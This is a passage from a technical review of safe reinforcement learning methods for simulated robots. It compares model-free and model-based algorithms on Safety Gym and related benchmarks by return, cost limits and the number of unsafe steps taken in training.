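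The first change is that CPO no longer looks much worse than the Lagrangian methods. On the 20 level-1 navigation tasks, the final cost was over the limit in 12 for CPO, 12 for TRPO-Lagrangian and six for PPO-Lagrangian. These counts penalize any method that hovers around the limit, because sampling noise alone will put it over about half the time. CPO looks better partly because of the code. Ji and colleagues ran it on PointGoal1 in their own implementation and in the one OpenAI released with Safety Gym. The returns were almost equal, but the cost was 1.10 times the limit in their implementation and 1.99 times in OpenAI's.

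The other change concerns Doggo. On DoggoCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian reached about three quarters of PPO's return at less than half the permitted cost, while PPO spent more than 800 of every 1,000 steps outside the permitted zone. A constrained method can evidently teach a four-legged robot to walk safely. The Goal tasks are more demanding because the robot must also steer between hazards whose positions change every episode. Results for Ant, the other four-legged robot, fit this explanation. On AntGoal2, PPO's return was 86.14 and no constrained method's return exceeded 6.27. On AntCircle2, however, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 65.72, with a cost of 22.45, compared with PPO's return of 84.80.

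The velocity tasks are much easier to make safe. Ji and colleagues calculate that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% on these tasks, compared with PPO. They also write that every constrained algorithm met the cost limit there, but their table has four exceptions out of 48. Three are within about 30% of the limit, and the fourth, TRPO-Lagrangian on the Humanoid task, is far above it at 59.85. Results on velocity tasks are a poor guide to results among obstacles, where a method that does very well on velocity tasks can fail.

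Ji and colleagues also tracked cost during training and found that PPO-Lagrangian was both far above and far below the limit more often than CPO. CPPO-PID, which uses the λ controller of Stooke and colleagues, was far above the limit less often, but its final policies were uneven. On CarGoal1 it ended with a return of 1.00 and a cost of 61.71, both worse than PPO's.

### What happens with a cost limit of zero

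A cost limit of 25 lets a method keep taking unsafe steps throughout training. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the target cost to zero for seven constrained algorithms, all built on TRPO, and extended Safety Gym with robots such as drones, jointed arms and walkers. They left out model-based methods because, they said, model-free ones rest on fewer assumptions. Most robots trained for 6 million steps and the high-dimensional ones for 30 million, in batches of 30,000, with two seeds.

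Their results include cost rates, so the total number of unsafe steps can be worked out. The figures below are for the Goal task with eight hazards, calculated assuming a cost of 1 per unsafe step, as in Safety Gym.

| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: final cost | Point: unsafe steps in training | Ant: return | Ant: final cost | Ant: unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 26.2 | 7.5 | 40,000 | 59.4 | 8.0 | 291,000 |
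| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 | 2.5 | 20,000 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 168,000 |
| CPO | 25.9 | 3.2 | 22,000 | 60.2 | 8.1 | 276,000 |
| Safety Layer | 19.1 | 3.5 | 34,000 | 24.1 | 46.0 | 1,065,000 |

TRPO ignores the cost and still ends at 7.5 per episode, well under Safety Gym's limit of 25, so hazards must be easier to avoid here than in PointGoal1. The useful comparison is between rows. On Point, TRPO-Lagrangian with a target of zero still took 20,000 unsafe steps in training, half as many as TRPO, and its final policy took 2.5 per episode. Zhao and colleagues report that CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods could not readily reach zero.

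The unsafe steps continue even though the penalty grows throughout training. With d = 0, J_c − d is never negative, so λ can only rise or stay where it is. At 2.5 unsafe steps per episode, a batch of 30,000 steps contains about 75 records of a robot inside a hazard. The algorithm has to estimate the danger of every other situation from those records before discarding them. This is close to what the 2019 conjecture predicts, although a policy that still acts partly at random to explore would enter some hazards even with a perfect estimate.

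TRPO-Lagrangian kept 97% of TRPO's return on Point but only 59% on Ant. CPO kept all of TRPO's return on Ant but did not reduce the final cost. Ray and colleagues found the same pattern: as the robot becomes harder to control, Lagrangian methods lose reward and CPO becomes less safe. Two seeds are too few to separate methods with close scores, but these differences are large.

Safety Layer works in another way. It leaves the policy alone and corrects each action just before the robot carries it out. It predicts the cost of the next step with a linear formula,

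predicted cost = g(s)·a + previous cost

where s is the robot's current state, a is the proposed action and g(s) is a learned vector of sensitivities. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, Safety Layer moves the action along g(s) by the smallest amount that brings the prediction back under it. This takes one line of algebra and needs no λ.

On the jointed arm with three controls, the method had a final cost of 0.5, compared with 23.9 for TRPO, but its return was only 4.2, compared with 19.9. On the drone it also had the lowest final cost of any method. On Ant, however, it took more than three times as many unsafe steps in training as TRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear formula, which fits a simple robot reasonably well but not a body with eight joints whose movements interact.

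Safety Layer is technically model-free, because it predicts only the cost and not the robot's next observation. But it resembles a very small world model that looks one step ahead, and it shares a weakness with the planners described earlier, because its corrections push the robot in the wrong direction when its predictions are wrong. It also needs data before it can correct anything, so Zhao and colleagues ran it without protection for the first third of training. On Ant, this meant 10 million steps of ordinary TRPO.

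### Reusing old data without a model

The three studies so far can't test the part of the 2019 conjecture about memory, because all their algorithms are on-policy. Zhao and colleagues list off-policy methods as future work. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) approached the problem with self-driving cars in mind. They objected that OpenAI's baselines need tens of millions of interactions because they are on-policy, and that limits above zero make little sense on a road. So they rebuilt five safety methods on TD3, an off-policy algorithm.

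They tested these methods on two driving tasks. In one, a four-wheeled car earns reward for driving forwards and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above 1.5 metres per second. The other uses the driving simulator MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic, and counts collisions and leaving the road as unsafe. Neither task belongs to Safety Gym, so the scores don't directly apply to PointGoal1, but the settings do show the effect of a replay buffer.

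Zhang and colleagues start λ at zero and update it by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Q_c − ε))

Q_c is the cost critic's estimate of the discounted future cost, ε = 0.1 is its limit, and η = 0.00001 is the learning rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.1 corresponds to about one unsafe step per 1,000, which is 25 times as strict as Safety Gym's limit. If the robot again takes 50 unsafe steps per 1,000, Q_c is about 5, and λ rises by 0.000049 per update and reaches 1 after about 20,000 updates. If the program updates λ once per environment step, this takes 20 episodes and about 1,000 unsafe steps, compared with 580 episodes and 29,000 unsafe steps in the estimate for SafePO.

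The two figures come from settings for different tasks, and a λ of 1 does not have exactly the same weight in both. The off-policy estimate is also too favorable, because the cost critic starts untrained and λ won't change until the critic has learned that hazards incur cost. But the gap has a solid cause, since an on-policy method adjusts λ once every 20 or 30 episodes and an off-policy one can do so at almost every step. Neither method uses a learned model of the environment.

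Adjusting λ sooner helps only if the cost critic is right. The best evidence from Safety-Gymnasium is the PointGoal1 comparison by Eckel and colleagues, described earlier. The off-policy SAC-Lagrangian earned a far higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same cost rate, but its final policy's cost was more than twice the limit. The robot learned from replay to reach goals but not to stay within the limit. On that evidence, replay alone doesn't produce the reduction in unsafe steps conjectured in 2019, though this is one task with three seeds, and a better-tuned λ might have done more. The result also makes later comparisons harder to interpret, because a model-based method that beats SAC-Lagrangian on cost may have a better predictor or may just be less prone to underestimating cost.

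Off-policy methods that correct or replace the policy's actions have a further expense. Recovery RL, another of the five methods in the kit, trains one policy to do the task and a second to get out of danger. A critic decides which of them drives:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost of the current step, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the step is unsafe, c = 1 and Q_risk is 1. Otherwise, Q_risk is the discounted value of the next state and action. It therefore stays between 0 and 1 and works like a probability of a future unsafe step, with later steps counting for less. With γ = 0.99 and the kit's threshold of 0.1, the recovery policy takes over when an inevitable collision is up to 229 steps away. That is a much longer warning than Safety Layer's single step, and longer than the plans model-based methods usually make.

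However, the critic needs to be trained on examples of collisions before it can predict them. Zhang and colleagues train it for the first fifth of the run without acting on its output, in both Recovery RL and their version of Safety Layer. In a run of one million steps, the critic would not protect the robot for the first 200,000 steps.

Every method in this section commits safety violations early in training. On-policy Lagrangian methods do so while λ rises, off-policy ones while the cost critic learns, and the correcting methods during a warm-up scheduled by the designer. Simmer also has an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues called inevitable. A learned model doesn't eliminate these early violations, but it could reduce them if a predictor needs fewer collisions than a critic to learn where the danger is.

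## Authors' own experiments with learned models of the sensor state

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, tested a learned model on Safety Gym's Goal task. Their method, RCE, learns how the robot's state changes and which states are unsafe. The state is a list of sensor readings and object positions. RCE picks each action by simulating hundreds of alternatives with the learned model.

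### How RCE chooses an action

RCE begins with 5,000 environment steps of random driving. It then alternates between retraining on all stored data and driving the robot for an episode.

1. **Dynamics.** Four neural networks for Point, or five for Car, learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each trains on 80% of the records, so the networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce.
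2. **Cost.** A classifier built from decision trees labels a state safe or unsafe. Unsafe records are rare. If they make up 2% of the data, a classifier that calls everything safe is right 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe records separately and cap the ratio of one to the other in training.
3. **Sampling.** Before every real step, the planner draws 500 random sequences of eight actions.
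4. **Scoring.** Every network plays out every sequence from the robot's current state. The planner averages the predicted reward over the networks but takes the worst predicted cost:

   cost of a sequence = Σ β^t · max over networks of c(predicted state), with β = 0.4

The planner counts a step as unsafe if even one network predicts that the robot will be in a hazard. It discards every action sequence with a predicted unsafe step and keeps the 12 with the highest reward among the rest, or all of them if fewer than 12 remain. If no sequence is safe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost. It then centres a new round of sampling on the sequences it kept. After at most eight rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and planning starts again.

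The small β matters only when every sequence is unsafe. A collision on the first step then counts as 1, while collisions on all seven later steps add up to only 0.67. The planner therefore delays the collision as long as possible, which gives it more chances to find a way to avoid it.

To test what the filter adds, Liu and colleagues built two planners that use the same networks and classifier. These planners subtract a large penalty from the reward for each predicted unsafe step instead of discarding unsafe sequences. MPC-CEM refines its samples over several rounds, as RCE does, while MPC-random draws 5,000 sequences once and takes the best.

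Close to a hazard, a large penalty works less well than a filter. Suppose only five of the 500 sequences are safe, and those five steer hard left, at 0.8, while the others go straight, at 0. MPC-CEM still uses 12 sequences to set its next round, so it takes the five safe ones and seven unsafe ones. Their average steering is 0.33, which may not be enough to avoid the hazard. RCE uses only the five safe ones and centres its next round on 0.8.

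The table gives unsafe steps in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | RCE | MPC-CEM | MPC-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE took between a third and a fifteenth as many unsafe steps as MPC-CEM. Its return was slightly lower, because the fastest route to a goal often runs through a hazard. This is the most trustworthy result in the paper despite the small number of seeds (three), because the gap is wide in all four tasks and the planners differ only in how they search. Still, 231 unsafe steps in 10,000 is about 23 per episode, just under Safety Gym's usual limit of 25. The filter can only remove collisions that the model predicts within eight steps.

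### The missing random steps

Liu and colleagues do not state whether these 10,000 steps include the 5,000 random ones, but the random steps seem to be extra. If they were included, RCE's total of 7 unsafe steps on CarGoal1 would mean that a randomly driven car took at most 1.4 per episode among eight hazards. PPO, which ignores hazards, took 59 per episode on that task in tests by Ji and colleagues. A random car covers less ground than a trained one, but 1.4 still looks too low.

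The random phase causes collisions, so leaving it out makes RCE look safer than it is. Suppose the robot on PointGoal1 took 48 unsafe steps per episode while driving at random, as PPO did after training. Five random episodes would add 240 unsafe steps to each planner's total, and the comparison would change from 16 against 184 to 256 against 424. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, criticise RCE's random data collection as risky in the real world.

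### RCE against model-free methods

Liu and colleagues also ran TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, using the code released with Safety Gym. They report that on PointGoal1 the planners converge after 5,000 steps in addition to the 5,000 random ones, while TRPO-Lagrangian needs 4 million. They call the planners 40 times more sample-efficient, but 4 million divided by 10,000 is 400. Their abstract claims an advantage of "several orders of magnitude", so the error is probably in the ratio rather than the step counts.

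They list no unsafe-step totals for the model-free methods because, they say, these are several orders of magnitude larger. That can't be true of the first 10,000 steps on PointGoal2, where even a robot that spent every step in a hazard would have only 43 times RCE's total. It could be true of whole runs. If TRPO-Lagrangian stayed exactly at a limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode for 4 million steps, it would collect 40,000, or 2,500 times the 16 that RCE collected on PointGoal1 in 10,000 steps. Most of that ratio comes from the longer run, however. If RCE continued for 4 million steps at its early rate of 1.6 per episode, it would collect 6,400, about a sixth of TRPO-Lagrangian's total.

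A comparison at 10,000 steps would not be informative either, because the model-free baselines update their policies once every 30,000 steps and have not learned anything by then.

The two families probably received different observations too. Liu and colleagues replaced pseudo-lidar with the relative coordinates of each object, because coordinates make the dynamics easier to learn, and dropped some noisy sensor channels. The coordinates rotate smoothly when the robot turns and shift smoothly when it drives forwards. A lidar bin is about 0.8 units wide at a distance of two units, and two hazards in the same bin merge into one reading, so the network would have to predict eight steps ahead from readings that don't separate them.

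Liu and colleagues describe replacing lidar with coordinates only for their own approach, so the model-free baselines presumably kept the lidar. If so, some of the 400-fold gap may come from better observations rather than from the model. Running TRPO-Lagrangian on coordinates would have separated the two effects. The comparison between RCE and MPC-CEM does not have this problem, because both planners use coordinates.

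The cost limit also affects the ranking. Liu and colleagues set it to 10 for the baselines instead of Safety Gym's 25, and found in their own tests that a low limit sharply reduces the baselines' return. RCE has no such limit because it rejects any action sequence with a predicted collision. Liu and colleagues rank methods by episodic cost and use return only to break ties. A Lagrangian method that works perfectly settles near 10 unsafe steps per episode, so it ranks below any planner that settles below 10, however much more return it earns. Ray and colleagues instead count every policy under the limit as feasible and then compare return as well as cost rate, so RCE's lower return would count against it.

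Even with generous allowances for all this, RCE very probably learns the Goal task with far fewer unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and the paper cannot attribute it to the learned model alone. (OmniSafe later reran RCE, and the next method, CAP, alongside model-free methods.)

### What planning costs

RCE saves environment steps by spending computation. For Point, each real step can take

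500 sequences × 8 steps × 4 networks × 8 rounds = 128,000 network evaluations

For Car, the planner uses five networks and makes up to 160,000 network evaluations per step. The planner stops early once its samples have converged, so the actual number can be lower. The classifier also has to label each predicted state. Over one 1,000-step episode, the Point planner makes up to 128 million network evaluations, while a TRPO-Lagrangian policy makes 1,000.

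The networks are also larger. Each dynamics network has three layers of 1,024 units, or at least two million weights, while the baselines' policy has two layers of 256 units and about 80,000 weights. Graphics cards reduce the waiting time by evaluating many sequences in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Even after training, a planner has to search before every action for as long as the robot is in use.

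Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, argue that planning may require too much computation at run time for robots that must react in real time. They add that a planner optimises reward only within its short horizon. This does little harm in the Goal task, because the robot earns reward for every bit of progress. An eight-step planner would be much less suited to a task that required a long detour away from the goal.

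### CAP: charging for uncertainty

RCE handles model error by believing the most pessimistic network. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a charge for uncertainty to the predicted cost:

conservative cost = c(s, a) + κ u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The justification is that a policy's real cost is at most its cost in the model plus a term proportional to the model's error along the policy's path. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, any policy that meets the cost limit with the penalty included also meets it in reality.

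For a world with finitely many states S and actions A, Ma and colleagues prove that the following u covers the error with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s:

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

A slightly larger u, with the number of training episodes inside the logarithm, covers every policy during training as well.

The guarantee is expensive. In an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and δ = 0.05, u is about 8.9/√n. The error that it bounds can never exceed 1, so the formula is uninformative until the agent has tried every action in every state 80 times, which takes more than 20,000 samples. Ma and colleagues used 15,000 in their grid experiment. They acknowledge that the formula can be so strict that no policy satisfies it, and in practice they use κ/√n and adjust κ after each episode:

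κ ← max(0, κ + α (J_c − d))

where α is a learning rate. If the last episode's cost was over the limit, the planner becomes more cautious, and if it was under, it becomes less so. Ma and colleagues describe this as a proportional-integral controller, but the published formula has only the integral part. It could therefore lag behind the cost in the way Stooke and colleagues found for λ.

On 100 randomly generated grids, with 30 policies trained on each, no CAP policy exceeded the limit. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies exceeded it. The best fixed penalty reduced that average to 0.7 but gave a return of 0.454, compared with 0.494 for CAP.

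The larger tests use two tasks from outside Safety Gym. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for speed but must keep its total speed over an episode under 152, half the total an unconstrained PPO agent reached. CAP plans 30 steps ahead in this task. It evaluates 500 action sequences in each of five rounds with five networks, which takes up to 375,000 network evaluations for each action the runner takes. FOCOPS, in the table, is another on-policy constrained method.

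| Method | Environment steps | Return | Episodic cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| CAP with κ = 0 | 100,000 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |

CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's final return and cost in a tenth of the steps, and 1.7% of its episodes exceeded the cost limit, compared with 10.8% for PPO-Lagrangian. By 100,000 steps, PPO-Lagrangian had no episodes over the limit, but only because it had not yet learned to run fast. Comparing the number of episodes over the limit at equal steps therefore favours the slower learner, and the share of episodes over the limit while learning a good policy is more informative.

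In the row with κ = 0, which has no penalty, the planner broke the limit in 80 of 100 episodes, a far worse record than PPO-Lagrangian's. Ma and colleagues equate this version with RCE, Liu and colleagues' planner, but they don't mention RCE's worst-case scoring, which is itself a precaution. With κ fixed at 10, the penalty was too large, and the runner never broke the limit but ended with a return of −37.

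The other task, Car-Racing, gives the agent a view of the track from above and a cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids. The cost limit is zero. CAP uses a latent world model here. After 200,000 steps it had a return of 21.7 and an episodic cost of 0.4, and about 93 of its 200 episodes had exceeded the limit. FOCOPS reached a return of 23.4 and a cost of 0.8 after a million steps, with 581 episodes over the limit. The PPO-Lagrangian agent learned to sit still. It exceeded the limit in 101 episodes during the first 200,000 steps and in none after that, but its return was −3.2.

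Ma and colleagues train a network to predict the cost but don't describe one for the reward. Their averages for CAP, such as 1.7 and 93.3, are consistent with three runs per task. They count episodes that exceed the cost limit, so their totals can't be compared with Safety Gym's counts of unsafe steps.

### PPO-Lagrangian with a learned model

Comparing a planner with PPO-Lagrangian changes several things at once, whereas Jayant and Bhatnagar keep PPO-Lagrangian and add a model to it. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, using data that the current policy collects in the environment. They then train the policy on episodes simulated by the ensemble, with the usual PPO-Lagrangian update. The tasks in their published code are PointGoal2 and CarGoal2.

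Imagined episodes have to be short because prediction errors build up, so their total cost can't be compared directly with the limit for a full episode. If a real episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost limit of 25, the equivalent limit for an imagined episode of 100 steps is about 2.5. A program that compares the imagined cost with 25 will accept a policy that is unsafe a quarter of the time. Jayant and Bhatnagar point out that short horizons lead to underestimates of cost, and correct for this with an extra setting that the experimenter has to choose.

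They report that their method needs about a quarter to a third as many environment steps as model-free PPO-Lagrangian and reduces cumulative hazard violations by about 60%. If the 60% refers to whole runs, their method had about 1.2 to 1.6 times as many violations per environment step as PPO-Lagrangian, and its total was lower only because training was shorter. At the same rate of violations, a run a quarter to a third as long would have had 67% to 75% fewer.

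Jayant and Bhatnagar also report better constraint satisfaction than CPO, and a higher return than an earlier model-based method at a competitive cost. Their networks predict only the next state, and their equations apply the reward and cost functions directly to imagined states, so their agent was apparently given both functions, whereas Liu and colleagues had to learn the cost.

### SMBPO: seeing a collision before it happens

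Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is safe itself but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. For example, a car may be going too fast towards a pedestrian to stop in time, even if it brakes immediately. They assume that the unsafe state follows within some number of steps H*, so an agent whose model predicts at least H* steps ahead can avoid irrecoverable states.

Their method, safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO), gives the agent a reward of −C on every step forever after it enters an unsafe state. They derive how large C has to be. An agent that takes a doomed action can collect the maximum reward r_max for at most H* steps before the penalties start, while a safe agent always collects at least the minimum, r_min. Safe actions come out ahead when

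C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 when H* = 10 and 1.73 when H* = 100. The larger H* requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect more reward before it reaches an unsafe state, and discounting shrinks the penalties that follow.

SMBPO trains a SAC-style policy and critic on imagined runs of 10 steps, each starting from a state the agent has visited in the real environment. One training record in ten is real data. In theory, SMBPO should use the most pessimistic prediction among the networks, but Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because pessimism limited exploration. RCE averages only the reward and uses the worst case for cost. An SMBPO training run takes up to 72 hours on one graphics card, but the trained policy chooses actions without search.

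The tasks are Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The robots earn reward for moving forwards. An episode ends when the robot falls over or, for HalfCheetah, when its head touches the ground. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, and the model learns the reward. Thomas and colleagues ran five seeds and plotted return against total violations. SMBPO matched or beat four model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. MBPO, the same algorithm without the penalty, learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations.

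SMBPO's baselines learn off-policy, so they also reuse old data. Its advantage over them is therefore better evidence that the model itself helps than RCE's advantage over TRPO-Lagrangian is. However, the model-free methods have to enter unsafe states to discover them, while SMBPO receives a description of them in advance, so the model may not explain the whole advantage. These tasks also have no obstacles, and one violation ends the episode, so they have no equivalent of a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

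Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, ran SMBPO as a baseline for their own method on versions of PointGoal and CarGoal with five hazards, again with five seeds. The robots received lidar readings and had to learn which states were unsafe. The new method predicts a range of values for the worst future violation and hands control to a separate safety policy when the upper part of that range is unsafe. Across four tasks, two from outside Safety Gym, they report returns comparable to those of the baselines, with far fewer violations in training.

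### Where these experiments agree

| Method | Tasks | Cost function | Reward function | Reported saving in environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | Safety Gym Goal | Learned | Probably given | 400 times, against TRPO-Lagrangian |
| CAP | HalfCheetah, Car-Racing | Learned | Not specified | 5 to 10 times, against FOCOPS |
| Model-based PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2, CarGoal2 | Apparently given | Apparently given | 3 to 4 times, against PPO-Lagrangian |
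| SMBPO | Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid | Given | Learned | No single figure |

(Liu and colleagues allow for either a given or a learned reward, but their published algorithm stores no rewards, and with relative coordinates a program can calculate the progress towards the goal.)

All of these authors found that a learned model reduces the environment steps needed to reach a given return. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, report 10 to 20 times fewer samples than model-free methods on simulated locomotion tasks, with about the same constraint satisfaction. Jayant and Bhatnagar found the smallest saving, three to four times, and changed the least between the two methods they compared. Their figure is therefore a more cautious estimate of the model's own contribution than 400 times, though it comes from one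 algorithm.

The experiments also show that a model alone does not make training safe. MPC-CEM used the same networks as RCE but took up to 15 times as many unsafe steps, CAP without its uncertainty penalty broke the limit in most episodes, and MBPO had more violations than SMBPO. RCE reduced violations by filtering out unsafe plans, CAP by penalising uncertainty, and SMBPO by penalising predicted disasters.

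A learned model also needs data before it can help prevent violations, and RCE, CAP and SMBPO all begin by taking random actions to collect it. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead starts with a trusted backup controller that takes over whenever the method cannot confirm from the learned model that the robot could recover. The method had some violations early in training, while the model was still inaccurate, but by the end it was perfectly safe on all ten control tasks tested, none of them from Safety Gym. On Hopper the backup controller intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and collected the survival bonus but never used what it had learned.

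## Authors' own experiments with latent world models

Most of the methods in the previous section predicted the robot's sensor readings or coordinates directly. That becomes impractical with a camera, because a 64 by 64 pixel color image contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with hazards. A latent world model predicts a compressed state instead.

### Learning and planning in a compressed state

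Several of the methods below use a design called the recurrent state-space model. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images, and later used it in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. At each step:

1. An encoder network turns the observation into a short code, z_t.
2. A recurrent network keeps a memory, h_t, of earlier codes and actions. From the memory, the current code and the action, it predicts the next code.
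3. Other networks predict the image, the reward and the cost from h_t and z_t.

These networks train together on sequences from the replay buffer. The training loss sums the errors in the image, the reward and the cost, and the gap between the predicted code and the code the encoder produces from the real observation. The memory matters because a forward-facing camera loses sight of a hazard as soon as the robot turns away, while pseudo-lidar covers the full circle.

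In imagined training, the policy acts inside the model for about 15 steps, starting from states the robot has visited. One critic estimates the reward after the last imagined step and another estimates the cost, so a hazard 40 steps away can still count against an action. Planning works much as it does in RCE, except that the program simulates the action sequences in the compressed state.

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a compressed state can be good enough for predicting reward but still omit the information needed to tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

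### Camera images against pseudo-lidar

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, tested a latent world model on SG6, the six-task subset of Safety Gym. Their agent, LAMBDA, receives only images from the robot's point of view. It keeps an estimate of which network weights are plausible given the data, and draws five versions of the world model from it. The policy acts in all five. LAMBDA then uses the highest of the five reward estimates, which encourages exploration, and the highest of the five cost estimates, which discourages risk. The weight on the cost follows

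λ ← max(0, λ + μ (J_c − d))

where J_c comes from the imagined sequences and μ grows during training, so the penalty reacts more strongly the longer the problem persists.

This takes a lot of imagined experience. After each real episode, LAMBDA makes 100 updates, each on 32 sequences of 50 states, and imagines 15 steps from every state in each of the five models:

100 × 32 × 50 × 5 × 15 = 12 million imagined steps

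That is 12,000 for every environment step. A run of one million environment steps took about 18 hours on one graphics card.

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA with five seeds and a cost limit of 25, for one million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 and two million on the other tasks. For comparison, they reran TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO under the 2019 protocol of Ray and colleagues, with pseudo-lidar, the same cost limit and 10 million steps (100 million for Doggo). The baselines therefore had different inputs from LAMBDA and five to fifty times as many steps.

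| Task | Return: LAMBDA | Return: TRPO-Lagrangian | Final cost: LAMBDA | Unsafe steps in training: LAMBDA | Unsafe steps in training: TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 34,000 | 290,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 43,000 | 570,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 23.1 | 36,000 | 270,000 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 21.7 | 76,000 | 280,000 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 21.4 | 34,000 | 170,000 |
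| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | −1.4 | 11.4 | 92,000 | 3,700,000 |

(The unsafe-step totals are cost rates multiplied by run lengths. The TRPO-Lagrangian columns are estimates, worked back from normalised scores.)

LAMBDA was the only method that finished under the limit in all six tasks. It also took 4 to 40 times fewer unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian, almost entirely because its runs were shorter. On PointGoal1, LAMBDA trained for a tenth of the time and took about an eighth of the unsafe steps, so its cost rate was higher. Averaged over the six tasks, its normalised cost rate was 0.466, compared with 0.399 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.407 for PPO-Lagrangian. LAMBDA was clearly safer per step only on PointGoal2, the one level-2 task.

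The cost rates are not quite a fair comparison either, because averaging over 10 million steps can hide a high cost rate early in training. The comparison lacks the number of unsafe steps TRPO-Lagrangian had taken by its millionth step. Because λ was still rising, its cost rate up to then was probably well above its average for the whole run.

LAMBDA's average normalised return of 1.53 over SG6 overstates how well it did against unconstrained PPO, because it includes a score of 5.4 on DoggoGoal1, where PPO's return works out at only about 1.1 after 100 million steps. PPO achieved high returns with Doggo in the tests by Ray and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, so the PPO run that As and colleagues used as the reference seems to have failed. Without Doggo, LAMBDA's average falls to 0.75 and CPO's rises from 0.70 to 0.98, although CPO broke the cost limit in every task.

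LAMBDA failed on PointPush1, where TRPO-Lagrangian did better. As et al. suspected that the camera was the cause, because the box blocks the robot's view of the goal during pushing, whereas pseudo-lidar passes through objects. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. The difference in inputs therefore worked against the model-based method here, which makes LAMBDA's advantage on the other tasks more impressive.

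### How much of the gain comes from imagination

Safe SLAC, a second camera-based method, helps separate the effect of LAMBDA's model from that of its replay buffer. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. It learns a latent model that predicts images, rewards and costs, but uses the model only to supply a compressed state, not to generate training data. The policy and critics learn from real stored sequences, as in SAC-Lagrangian.

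Hogewind and colleagues also tested on SG6 with image observations and a limit of 25, using three seeds. On PointGoal2, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more environment steps than LAMBDA to reach LAMBDA's final return, then kept improving up to two million steps. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 it ended with a higher return than LAMBDA. It found a safe policy on nearly every task and, like LAMBDA, made little progress on PointPush1.

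If a method without imagined data comes this close, much of LAMBDA's saving over TRPO-Lagrangian probably comes from reusing old data and from a good compressed state. The 40% is only a rough guide to what imagination adds on PointGoal2, because the two methods also differ in their critics and in how they set λ. Hogewind and colleagues also took the scores for LAMBDA and the model-free baselines from the paper by As and colleagues, so they compare three seeds of Safe SLAC with published final values. The model-free methods still had pseudo-lidar and far longer runs.

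Hogewind and colleagues report Safe SLAC's cost in test episodes but not its cost rate in training, so their results don't show how many unsafe steps model-based and model-free methods take in training. Safe SLAC begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, six times the 10,000 steps over which Liu and colleagues counted RCE's unsafe steps.

In Safe SLAC, Hogewind and colleagues first tried to set λ from the cost critic's predictions, as earlier SAC-based methods do. The critic's errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard remedies did not help. Using the real cost of each training episode instead worked. This finding is relevant to all off-policy methods, and a poor cost critic may also explain SAC-Lagrangian's high final cost in the tests by Eckel and colleagues.

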